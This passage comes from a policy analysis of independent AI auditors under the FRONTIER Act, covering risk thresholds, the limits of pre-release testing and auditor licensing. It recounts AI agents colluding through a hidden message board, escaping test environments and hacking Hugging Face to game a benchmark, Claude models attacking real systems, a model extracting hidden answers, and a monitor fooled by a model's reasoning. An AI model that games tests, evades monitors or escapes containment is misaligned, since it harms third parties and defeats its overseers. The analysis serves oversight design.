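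A very useful model could pass even if it were very dangerous. If Corran's model had $30 billion in benefits, it would be acceptable as long as the probability of the attack was below 15 percent a year. Few of the people who might die in the attack would agree to that, especially if most of the benefits went to Corran and its customers.

The comparison is also lopsided, because the IVO would weigh all the benefits against only the risk of single incidents above the bill's threshold. It would not count forty separate incidents that killed 20 people each.

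The definition requires precautions adequate to "ensure" that the benefits outweigh the risk, and an IVO could take this to mean that a model must pass even on a pessimistic estimate. Corran would then fail if the IVO thought the chance was probably 0.5 percent but could easily be 2 percent. That strict reading is more sensible for a law about catastrophes, but the bill doesn't require it, and an IVO that wanted to keep Corran's business would have a reason to prefer the more lenient one.

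### Who should set the standard

In their September letter to the Senate, ARI and 19 other organizations asked Congress to have the government, not AI companies, set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards". They argued that companies had broken the public's trust, had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents, and had left outsiders unable to tell whether they were keeping even their own commitments. They also wanted mandatory independent audits. A binding standard would stop companies from choosing thresholds they know they will meet.

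The usual objection is that the government would be too slow. Fathom, a nonprofit that developed and promotes the IVO model, says AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law can. Under its proposal, the single public standard would be adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, and licensed verifiers would compete to find better ways of checking whether it is met. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, quoted by the Office of Lori Trahan, also thinks independent verifiers can adapt in ways that static rules can't. Companies would learn to pass a fixed list of tests, and auditors would keep running them after they had stopped finding problems.

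The coalition mainly objects to companies setting the rules, while Fathom mainly objects to the government prescribing the methods. These objections are compatible, and the July text is meant to address both. Congress would define acceptable mitigation, the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements, and IVOs would propose the methods.

The definition is too loose to hold competing auditors to a common standard. If one IVO can honestly say 0.5 percent and another 2 percent, a developer will hire the one that says 0.5. Brundage and colleagues warn that rigid standards turn into box-ticking, while flexible ones invite companies to shop for favorable opinions. A working auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible audit market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

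Competition among IVOs also gives less protection than its supporters suggest. A variety of methods across the industry helps show which ones work, but Corran would need only one IVO. If that IVO's method missed a problem, a rival's better method would help only if the Under Secretary ordered another assessment to check the findings, which the July text allows.

It is probably best for the government to set the acceptable level of risk and for auditors to choose the tests. The government would state the largest acceptable probability for each kind of catastrophe, how confident an auditor must be that a model is below it, and which benefits, if any, count. Auditors would still disagree about the probabilities, but they would have to do so openly and on the same scale. If the government set a limit wrong, the mistake would affect every company at once, which is a reason to review the limits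 often.

Under the July text, the Under Secretary could do some of this by setting minimum requirements for assessments that specify a time period, a way of counting benefits and a level of confidence. A ceiling on risk that applies regardless of benefits would probably require a change to the bill, because the bill defines acceptable mitigation by weighing risk against benefits.

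## What testing before release can show

A legal limit on the probability of a catastrophe would be useful only if auditors could estimate that probability. Before release, much of their evidence comes from tests, which are far better at showing that a model can do something dangerous than at showing that it can't.

Suppose Corran's auditor asks a new model to take over a mock company network. If it succeeds even once, the auditor knows that the model has the ability, at least under those conditions. If it fails ten times, the auditor knows much less. A model that succeeds on 10 percent of its attempts has a fair chance of failing ten times in a row:

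0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

A criminal who could make 100 independent attempts with that model would almost certainly succeed at least once. More test runs reduce this uncertainty, but they don't help if the model failed because it ran out of time, had poor tools or wasn't given the right task. Models can also behave differently when they recognize a test.

### Time, effort and tools

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has studied whether models complete more hacking tasks when they can use more tokens. AISI and Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI, gave models a much larger token budget than testers usually allow. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8 percent of the institute's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. Success rates rose by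 roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled.

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens but might reach 30 percent with 50 million. That is a gain of about 5.4 percentage points each time the token budget doubles. Corran's framework calls for extra safeguards once the break-in rate passes 20 percent. At that rate of gain, the model would reach 20 percent at about 14 million tokens, so Corran could stay under the threshold by testing with a smaller budget.

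Cost is a weak reason for doing so. Runs at AISI's 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, so a thousand would cost about $10,000. However, AISI's finding covers only hacking, and AISI notes that results from METR, the research group that reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report, suggest the pattern may not hold for all software engineering.

A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that controls which tools the model can use and how much of its earlier work it can see. The AI software company MindStudio describes a benchmark of games on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with one built for it. The two harnesses differed mainly in whether they kept the model's reasoning between turns and how they trimmed a long history. A customer could just as easily find a harness that improves a dangerous skill such as hacking,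 perhaps months after the auditor has left.

### Two outside evaluations

AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, before its deployment in 2026. One test was a simulated attack called "The Last Ones", which has 32 steps and would take human experts about 20 hours. According to The Decoder, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, the model took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model averaged 16. AISI expected the results to improve with more tokens.

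This is strong but limited evidence of a dangerous ability. The simulated network was small, nobody was defending it, and the model started with a foothold inside. A real company with a good security team would be harder to attack, but AISI's result can't show how much harder.

AISI later received a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, up from three, though ten attempts are too few to be sure that the improvement was real. The newer version also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. An approval based on tests of the earlier version would have relied on an underestimate of what the newer one could do, even though both had the same name.

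AISI is also running out of hard tasks. It has a separate set of shorter hacking tasks, the longest of which would take an expert about 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six tasks rated at eight hours or more on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. When a model solves every task, the tester can't tell how much harder a task it could solve.

METR (2026) set out to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's unedited written reasoning and answers to a questionnaire about risk. But cheating by the model complicated the measurement. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

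| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Which one matters most depends on what is being assessed. Cheating should count as failure when estimating how much honest work Sol can do, but how far it gets by breaking the rules is relevant to the risk of loss of control.

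METR still concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. It relied partly on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI progress. This conclusion seems reasonable, but it is an expert's inference from incomplete evidence, and a law that treated it as a passing grade would overstate what it shows. METR warned readers not to regard the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information.

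Short release schedules make all this harder. METR published its evaluation on 26 June 2026, the day a limited preview of Sol began. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses and hardening the system. General release was due on 9 July, according to the forum announcement *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*. To measure a time horizon of 270 hours properly, METR would need tasks that take a person almost seven weeks of full-time work, and would have to pay people to complete some of them for comparison. Nobody can do that if the model launches two weeks after training ends. Testers would have to build such tasks well in advance, without knowing exactly what the next model can do.

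### Changes after the test

Even a thorough test covers only one version of a model in one setting. A customer who fine-tunes the model may change both what it can do and how it behaves, so tests of the original may reveal little about the new version. For example, Anthropic trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged reward hacking, or getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. In a simplified simulation of a cyberattack on another company, the variant attacked in 38 percent of runs. The ordinary Opus 4.8 and seven other Claude models never attacked.

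Developers also let many copies of a model work together. GPT-5.6 launched with an "ultra mode" that divides complex work among subagents. Suppose each of 500 agents has a 1 percent chance of finding a way into a network, and any agent that succeeds tells the others. A test of one agent would probably find no way in, but the group would have a better than 99 percent chance of getting in if the agents' chances are independent.

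### The 2026 break-ins

Something like this happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it to training runs in May, when agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began leaving messages for one another on a shared internal service and found a way to reach the internet. In early July their activity caused an outage, and OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its hacking tests. By 8 July the agents had a new message board. Over the next few days they shared stolen credentials, divided up the work and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters before its security staff discovered what was happening on 19 July.

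The agents were trying to do well on a test called ExploitGym. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board during the incident were among those 198. Often the agents already had the answer but wrongly believed the grader would reject it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also found that training may have rewarded similar behavior.

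OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It found three incidents in July and a fourth in August, all in hacking tests that one outside partner had built. Anthropic had told its models they had no internet access, but the partner's machines were connected by mistake. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Another incident involved an internal research model, which stopped when it identified its target as real. The remaining one involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

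On 4 August AISI reported a case from its own testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet, which it had deliberately been given access to.

A release gate would have done little in any of these cases:

| Incident | Model | Status at the time | Position of a release gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI's internal research model, which did most of the hacking | Not intended for release | Did not apply |
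| Hugging Face | GPT-5.6 Sol | In limited preview since 26 June | Already passed |
| Anthropic's tests | Early version of Opus 4.6 | Unfinished version | Still ahead |
| Anthropic's tests | Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 | Production models, in tests of a kind that Anthropic runs before release | Still ahead or already passed |
| Anthropic's tests | Internal research model | In-house only | Did not apply |
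| AISI's test | Mythos 5 | Production model, under outside testing | Still ahead or already passed |

By 21 July, Sol was OpenAI's latest publicly available model (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing*, 2026). METR had evaluated it less than a month earlier, and a release gate based on that evaluation would probably have allowed its release. The exact release dates of Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 make little difference, because the gate would not yet have applied to an unreleased model and could no longer stop the release of one already out.

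The SAFE AI Act draft would require approval before internal use, which covers more than approval before release, but this alone would not prevent escapes. The models broke out during training and testing, and any approval would depend on similar tests. Testers often turn off a model's safeguards to see what it can do, so a law that requires more testing will also create more chances for an escape.

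The incidents also show that tests predict conduct poorly. Anthropic says its pre-release audits did not warn it of misbehavior this severe. It had never given a model a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signs about whether the setting was real. Once it built such a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs, compared with 31 percent for Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. These rates may be too high, because the software running the test was meant to provoke bad behavior. Still, the test would have been a useful warning if Anthropic had thought of it earlier.

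Haste affected the first explanation too. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) came out a week after the company began its search and treated the incidents mainly as operational failures. In September, after more experiments, Anthropic revised that view and concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned their way around evidence that their targets were real. It said that its wish to disclose the incidents quickly had limited the first analysis. An examiner facing a launch date would be under similar pressure, and the developer would have a strong reason to prefer the less damaging explanation.

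### The containment proposal

In August, Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said that the bill assumes companies will do a lot to contain their models and encourages third parties to check, but that he wanted explicit guidelines on what containment requires (Defense One, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). He was still asking for advice on how to write them, and hoped for a markup in September. That was optimistic, since the House had only one week in session left before November (Irwin, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, 2026).

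A simple rule that someone must check every test machine's connections before testing begins would probably have prevented Anthropic's four incidents. The company believes they would not have happened if the machines had been cut off from the internet as intended.

OpenAI's case is harder because it had turned off internet access for many of the training environments, and the agents got around the restriction through a service that OpenAI allowed them to use. A company could comply with a rule that only required it to turn off the internet and still suffer the same breach. A better rule would require people to try to break out of the test environment themselves, and would require live monitoring that can stop a run.

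Instructions to the model are a poor substitute. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident and added a reminder to attack only the permitted targets, the model stopped 90 percent of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40 percent of the time if it came three turns earlier.

Congress should not ban internet access during tests altogether, because some dangers are hard to study without it. AISI had a reason to give Mythos 5 a live connection. But a tester who connects a model to the internet needs to watch it closely enough to intervene, and a containment rule should cover outside testers as well as developers.

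### Auditing safeguards, security and conduct

If tests can't show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, an auditor can assume the model has it and assess whether the company's precautions would hold. This is the best answer to the problems above, and METR's response to the incidents is consistent with this approach. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases of AI agents acting against users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results, and that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

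Anthropic's incidents support the reply. The earliest happened in January, but Anthropic found none of them until July. A security auditor could have discovered the open connection by trying to load a public web page from a test machine, without knowing anything about the model's abilities.

Anthropic later ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 records. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When that reasoning was removed, it flagged about 50 percent. An auditor who only confirmed that Anthropic had a monitor would have missed this weakness, so auditors should test monitors on examples of bad behavior and count how many they catch.

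The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* argues that reasonable monitoring, including the kind OpenAI routinely applies to its public products, would have caught the problem. In late May, one of the company's teams noticed the message board activity and some of the forbidden internet access, but the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know about the message board. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors primarily need access to people. An auditor who had talked to that team at OpenAI in June might have done more good than one with access to a large number of documents.

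About 45 days passed between the agents' first internet access, on 26 May, and the sharing of Hugging Face credentials on 10 July. An auditor who visited once a year, on a random day, would have had about a one in eight chance of arriving in that window. An IVO working continuously, as the July text expects, would have had a much better chance, provided that it looked at training runs as well as finished models.

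Auditing conduct mostly finds problems that have already begun. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the nonprofit AI lab Transluce, similarly told Krywko that having people review a sample of a model's everyday interactions does not let anyone anticipate new problems. Tests designed for that purpose can do so at least sometimes, so auditors need both methods.

Auditors also need to choose where to look. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI and covered events from 26 June to 13 July. This period excluded the warning signs in May and the agents' takeover of the OpenAI cluster on 19 July. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked for an analysis of a limited period. Anthropic agreed to give METR eight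 weeks, with an option to extend, and access to records from outside the period of its incidents.

Audits of precautions are least useful for a model whose weights the developer plans to publish. The developer could not control the copies, so an auditor would have to rely mainly on tests of what the model can do, which are weak evidence that it is harmless. It is therefore reasonable to demand much larger test budgets, tests of fine-tuned versions and a wide margin below any danger threshold before such a model is released.

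## How auditors would be licensed

Few people can test a monitor, search a data center for forgotten copies of the weights, and tell a real record from a backdated one. A developer choosing its own auditor may prefer an auditor who lacks these skills. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, anyone assessing a very large developer as an IVO would need a license from the Under Secretary, who could also revoke it.

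Hashim and colleagues report that the November update also relies on IVOs. However, the update may not keep the July text's deadlines and grounds for revocation.

### Getting a license

The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules. This deadline is optimistic, because the office would have to publish a draft, collect public comments and respond to them, which often takes federal agencies more than a year.

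Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a firm seeking a license would submit a plan describing its tests and methods and how it would keep them current as models change. The plan would also explain how the firm would prescribe corrections and check that a developer had made them. It would name any subcontractors and give the technical qualifications of everyone doing the work.

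Garrick would have to report its sources of funding and revenue, and audit its own staff and leaders for ties to the AI industry. The Under Secretary could license it only after finding that it had demonstrated its independence from that industry. The rules would have to define independence carefully, because most people who know how to test frontier models have worked for or been paid by a company that builds them, and a strict definition would exclude nearly all the qualified applicants. A waiting period for former employees and a ban on owning AI companies' shares would be more practical.

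The other required finding is badly worded. It requires "every element" of Garrick's plan to be adequate to ensure that the models it assesses achieve acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk. No auditor's plan can ensure that, because an auditor can find a weak safeguard and recommend a better one, but only the developer can install it. Congress should instead require a finding that the plan is adequate to determine whether a developer's mitigation is acceptable.

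Panels of experts on particular catastrophic risks would advise the Under Secretary on issuing and revoking licenses. A panel on biological weapons, for instance, could judge the quality of Garrick's biology tests. The Under Secretary's minimum requirements for assessments could make different IVOs' results easier to compare, for example by setting a minimum token budget for a hacking test.

The July text sets no deadline for deciding on an application and no expiry date for licenses, but the rules could set both. If licenses lasted two or three years, auditors would be re-examined routinely, whereas an examination begun only after a complaint would look like an accusation.

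### Subcontracting and supervision

Garrick could hire specialists for parts of an assessment, such as a biology laboratory or a company that tests network security by breaking in. The specialists would have to meet the same rules on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality, and Garrick would remain responsible for the whole report. This would let a small IVO cover several very different risks. It could also make the market look more varied than it is, because if every IVO hired the same biology laboratory, anything that laboratory overlooked would be missing from every report.

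The Under Secretary would supervise IVOs mainly through their reports and the records supporting them. In each report, Garrick's lead assessor would have to certify that the firm was qualified and had no conflicts of interest.

The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, would study the market every year. It would count the licensed IVOs, estimate whether they could meet demand, and look for barriers to entry and threats to their independence. Its first report would be due within a year of enactment, when there might be only one or two IVOs to study.

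### Losing a license

The Under Secretary would have to revoke a license after making any of six findings, including the following. Garrick would lose its license if its plan proved materially misleading, if it departed from the plan badly enough to impair its work, or if a change such as a new owner compromised its independence. It would also lose the license if it failed in its legal duties as an IVO or if new technology made its methods obsolete.

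The last of the six findings is that models Garrick verified had failed to achieve acceptable mitigation. Garrick could defend itself by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer's failure to act was entirely to blame. This defense encourages Garrick to report problems openly, but also to list every weakness it can think of, and the developer may then have trouble picking out the few recommendations that matter.

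Revoking a license over obsolete methods seems too harsh, because a test can become too easy for new models, as some of AISI's did, even if nobody did anything wrong. The rules should let an IVO replace its tests by a set date. They could do this because the July text also calls for provisions on when an IVO must take corrective action.

Still, the threat of losing the license has to be serious, because little else would discipline a careless IVO. If a model that Garrick had assessed caused a catastrophe, the July text would protect Garrick from almost all lawsuits. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

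Revocation would also create a problem for Garrick's client. A very large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million a day if it has no licensed IVO, and the July text gives no grace period for finding a replacement. If Corran's IVO lost its license, Corran could arguably be breaking the law the next day, through no fault of its own. That alone might make the Under Secretary hesitate to revoke a license. A 90-day transition, with the outgoing IVO handing over its records, would fix this.

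### Does the yearly auditor need a license?

Auditors would not need a license under the July text. A "large" developer could hire any third party with demonstrated competence for its yearly compliance audit, provided that neither had a financial interest in the other. The auditor would need experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety, but a firm could meet that requirement by having once hired a single consultant.

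Bexcombe would choose its own auditor, and nobody in government would check the auditor beforehand. The Under Secretary might learn of a poor choice only from the finished report, which must list the people involved and describe their methods. The government could then seek a penalty from Bexcombe for hiring an unqualified auditor, but it would have no license to revoke, so the auditor could continue to work for other clients.

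The June draft of the Great American AI Act was stricter about this. A licensed IVO would have done the compliance check as well as the adequacy assessment, and every large developer, as the draft defined the term, would have had to hire one, according to the news site Cybersecurity Dive. The July text therefore dropped the requirement for licensed auditors for some companies and some of the work.

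The June draft also gave the licensing job to CAISI, the existing AI testing office, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Unlike a new Under Secretary, CAISI would already know from its own work what a good evaluation looks like. But if CAISI also tested models itself, it might be slow to license firms that challenged its methods.

The MONITOR Act relies on IVOs and requires approval before release, so the supply of licensed auditors would matter more than under the July text. If approval depended on an IVO's report, a developer that couldn't find an available IVO couldn't release its model. The SAFE AI Act draft avoids this problem by having government staff do the testing.

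### What a licensing test should measure

The licensing office should directly test each applicant's technical skill and security, whether enough of its staff have clearances, whether its findings are repeatable, and how it does on cases whose answers it doesn't know. Otherwise the office could easily end up grading paperwork. An applicant might submit an excellent plan, written by people who will never do an assessment, and still be unable to find a fault that a developer wanted to hide.

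The office could test technical skill by giving the team that will do the work a model and a week to find out how dangerous it is. The team should be able to build a good harness, notice when the model is cheating and explain what the team's results don't cover. A résumé is weak evidence of these skills because the methods change so fast that someone who was an expert in 2024 may be out of date.

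The applicant's own security is easy to neglect, but an IVO with three clients would hold unredacted records of the weak points at three of the world's leading AI companies, which might make it a better target for spies than any one of them. The applicant should have to withstand the same kind of attacker as its clients. A cheaper solution is to do the most sensitive work on the client's premises and keep as little as possible afterward.

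Some staff would need security clearances to read intelligence on topics such as which groups are trying to build biological weapons. A top secret clearance commonly took around eight months in 2025, so an IVO that hired staff only after winning a client would start its audit late. Requiring clearances for everyone would be a mistake because it would exclude most of the foreign citizens who work in AI research. A small cleared team could write the threat scenarios, and uncleared colleagues could test models against them.

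To test repeatability, the office could give two applicants the same model, records and time, then compare their reports. Small differences in scores are normal, but if one applicant calls a safeguard strong and the other calls it useless, at least one of their methods needs improvement.

Blind cases would be the most informative test. The office would prepare mock companies with planted faults, such as an approval signed after the launch, a test machine with an undisclosed internet connection, or a monitor that misses nearly everything. In a similar exercise in 2025, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong. Three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, did not.

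Suppose the test has 20 planted faults and the pass mark is 17. An applicant who normally finds 90 percent of faults would pass about 87 percent of the time, and one who finds 60 percent would pass less than 2 percent of the time. The test is much worse at separating good applicants from fairly good ones, because an applicant who finds 80 percent would still pass about 41 percent of the time. Some of the mock companies should have no faults, so that an applicant can't pass by calling everything dangerous.

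The cases would be expensive to build and would leak once enough applicants had seen them. But the office could reuse them to retest licensed IVOs each year, and it would need few cases because there would be so few IVOs.

### What accreditation standards add

Accreditation already covers some of this. Two international bodies, ISO and the IEC, publish the standards that most accreditors use. ISO/IEC 17025 is for laboratories, and requires competent staff, valid methods and results traceable to the original measurements. ISO/IEC 17020 has detailed rules on impartiality and is for inspection bodies, which rely more on professional judgment. An IVO does both kinds of work, so it might reasonably need accreditation under both standards. ISO/IEC 17011 governs the accreditors themselves.

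ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how an organization manages its AI systems, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the firms that certify companies against it. A 42001 certificate means that a company has suitable policies, responsibilities and reviews, but not that any particular model is safe. Anthropic announced such a certificate in January 2025, and a year later its models began breaking into real systems during tests. The certifier may still have done its job well, because the standard does not require testing whether a model can break out of a test environment.

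None of these standards sets a limit on the probability of a catastrophe or gives a method for estimating that probability. An accreditor could confirm that Garrick follows its methods consistently and keeps good records, but the Under Secretary would still need the blind cases to learn whether the methods work.

### Three existing schemes

The US government already relies on outside assessors in several fields. NIST, the standards agency within Commerce, runs the National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP). A laboratory applies and pays a fee, and technical experts review its documents, visit, and watch its staff at work. The laboratory also takes proficiency tests, in which it measures something and NVLAP compares the result with a reference value or with other laboratories' results. The laboratory must answer any criticisms before NVLAP accredits it. Accreditation lasts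 a year, and the experts return in the first renewal year and every two years after that.

FedRAMP is the program that checks the security of cloud services for federal agencies. Before a firm can do these checks, A2LA, a private accreditor, assesses it against ISO/IEC 17020 and some additional FedRAMP requirements. Once FedRAMP recognizes the firm, cloud companies can hire it to test a service and write a report. Government officials then decide whether agencies may use the service.

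The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is for defense contractors that handle sensitive information. An assessment firm applies to a private body called the Cyber AB and undergoes a foreign ownership check. Pentagon staff then test the firm's own security against the standard it will apply to contractors. The firm's assessors must complete training and pass exams and background checks. The firm can begin work before it has ISO/IEC 17020 accreditation, but must get it within 27 months.

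| Scheme | Approved assessors | Who needs them | Known delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLAP, for cryptography | About 20 laboratories | Makers of encryption products for federal use | Products often waited over a year for NIST to review the laboratories' results in 2023 and 2024 |
| FedRAMP | About 40 firms | Cloud companies selling to federal agencies | Final government review took over a year, cut to about five weeks by July 2025 |
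| CMMC | About 80 firms in late 2025 | About 76,600 contractors, by the Pentagon's estimate | The first firm won approval about a year and a half after the Cyber AB began |

The CMMC figures imply a serious shortage of assessors. Certificates last three years, so once the rules apply in full, contractors will need about 25,500 assessments a year. With 80 firms, each would have to do about 320 a year, or more than one every working day.

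FedRAMP and the cryptography program had enough assessors, but the government office that did the final review was slow. Hiring more laboratories would not have helped and might have made the queue longer. The July text avoids this kind of queue because it doesn't require an official to read the IVO's report before a model is released, but the MONITOR Act could recreate it.

### A market of about five clients

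The very large tier would contain roughly five companies, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the July text. If an IVO needed 20 specialists per client, auditing all five would take about 100 people. That is a small number to recruit, but the yearly auditors of the "large" developers would compete for the same specialists.

Five clients can't support 80 assessment firms, or probably even ten. A better comparison is the testing of US voting machines, where a few manufacturers dominate and NVLAP evaluates the laboratories. By 2020 only two laboratories had federal accreditation for this work. In 2008, when a handful were operating, the government suspended one for about five months over problems with its testing. Manufacturers whose machines were being tested there had to wait or start again at another laboratory.

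Suppose there are three IVOs, two with two clients each and one with a single client. The Under Secretary and the IVOs would know that revoking the license of one of the larger IVOs would leave two of the five clients without an assessor, and that the remaining IVOs might not have the staff to take over.

The July text makes the shortage more likely at the start, because the first license would begin the one-year period for all five companies, even if Garrick were the only IVO and could take only one. The deadline should depend on whether licensed IVOs have enough capacity for all five.

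Two practices from CMMC would carry over well: testing an assessor's own security before it sees anyone else's secrets, and letting a capable firm start work while it completes its formal accreditation. NVLAP's proficiency tests are also a good model for the blind cases. However, frontier AI has no equivalent to the volume of routine work in these schemes. A CMMC assessor can learn from hundreds of similar contractors, but an IVO may see only one or two developers, each with unusual systems that change every few months.

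### Competing verifiers or accredited ones?

Fathom, the nonprofit behind the IVO model, expects competition among licensed verifiers to keep the quality of their work high, as long as the government revokes the license of any whose work "does not hold up in the field". Fathom says it gets its money from philanthropists and takes none from corporations, though it has put its reputation behind the idea.

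Catastrophes are rare, so it is hard to judge an auditor by whether its clients have had one. Suppose that a client of a careful IVO has a 0.1 percent chance of a catastrophe each year, and a client of a careless one has a 1 percent chance. After ten years with one client, the careless IVO would still have about a 90 percent chance of a spotless record. Fathom's approach could work much better if the government counted smaller failures, such as missed break-ins, and published each IVO's scores on the blind cases. IVOs could then compete on these results as well as on price and friendliness.

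Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, puts more weight on professional standards. Desai runs Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so rules requiring accreditation would probably bring it business. The article criticizes a White House accord of 29 September 2026, in which AI companies agreed to use outside assessors, because it doesn't define who qualifies, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, clear methods and independent review of the assessors' work, with accreditation where appropriate.

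These requirements are sensible even though Desai has a stake in them. The article also concedes that neither technical evaluators nor assurance firms are qualified for the whole job. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance firms know how to examine controls and evidence. An established assurance firm would get accredited more easily than a small research group like METR, which may be better at the harder half of the work. A provisional license or a partnership with an assurance firm would keep such groups in the market.

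The market for auditors may take shape before Congress decides on licensing. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors. By the time a federal license exists, those auditors will have staff in place and know their clients' systems. That experience will be valuable, but the Under Secretary should require them to take the same blind tests as other applicants.

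There may also be too few customers to justify building a private market. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a different proposal, points out that private assessors would have to start from scratch, and that with about five frontier labs, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. Private IVOs could probably pay more and hire faster than a federal agency. But even a system that relies on them should have a small government team able to take over an assessment at short notice, because without one the Under Secretary would find it very hard to revoke a license.

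## Who pays the auditor and how independence is protected

An auditor should fear losing its license more than losing a client, but it might not under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives. Each developer would choose its own auditor, and the Under Secretary would hesitate to shut down an IVO that its clients couldn't easily replace. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* calls this kind of arrangement a key design flaw. The auditors that companies hire under the White House accord would have the same conflict of interest.

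The July text offers some protection against this. It would ban financial ties between Bexcombe and its yearly auditor, and would not let Bexcombe make payment depend on the audit's results. Bexcombe therefore couldn't pay a bonus for a clean report, but it could still hire a friendlier firm the next year, and the auditor would know that from the start.

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* criticizes an OpenAI proposal because it would let developers hire their own auditors without requiring those auditors to hold a government license or follow rules on financial independence. Licensing helps, but Corran would still choose which licensed IVO to hire.

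### Lost fees and a lost license

Suppose Garrick, an invented IVO, finds a serious weakness at Corran. If Garrick reports it, Corran will switch to another IVO, which will cost Garrick $10 million in future fees. If Garrick leaves it out and the Under Secretary finds out, Garrick will lose its license, which is worth $40 million. Thinking only about money, Garrick should report the weakness if:

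chance of getting caught × $40 million > $10 million

The fear of losing the license therefore outweighs the fees only if the government catches leniency more than 25 percent of the time. If the Under Secretary revoked the license in only half of the cases caught, the government would have to catch leniency more than 50 percent of the time.

Having few clients makes this much worse. A license is worth $40 million to an IVO with four clients worth $10 million each. An IVO with 20 such clients would be risking $200 million to protect $10 million, so a chance of getting caught above 5 percent would deter it. That threshold rises to 50 percent with two clients and 100 percent with one, because losing the only client would cost as much as losing the license. Since there are only about five very large developers, most IVOs would probably have one or two clients.

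Most auditors care about more than money, and Corran might keep Garrick even after a bad report. Both would lower these percentages. But leniency is hard to catch. Unless someone repeats the assessment, the government may discover the leniency only after an incident, and even a careless IVO could go many years without one. Bexcombe's yearly auditor would have no license to lose.

Developers can also pay auditors in computing. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paid for the credits METR used to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and puts the cost in tokens at $400,000. Few nonprofits could easily afford that, but an investigator shouldn't have to ask the company it is investigating for a favor. The law should require developers to supply whatever computing an audit reasonably needs, as part of the auditor's right of access.

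### The Gujarat experiment

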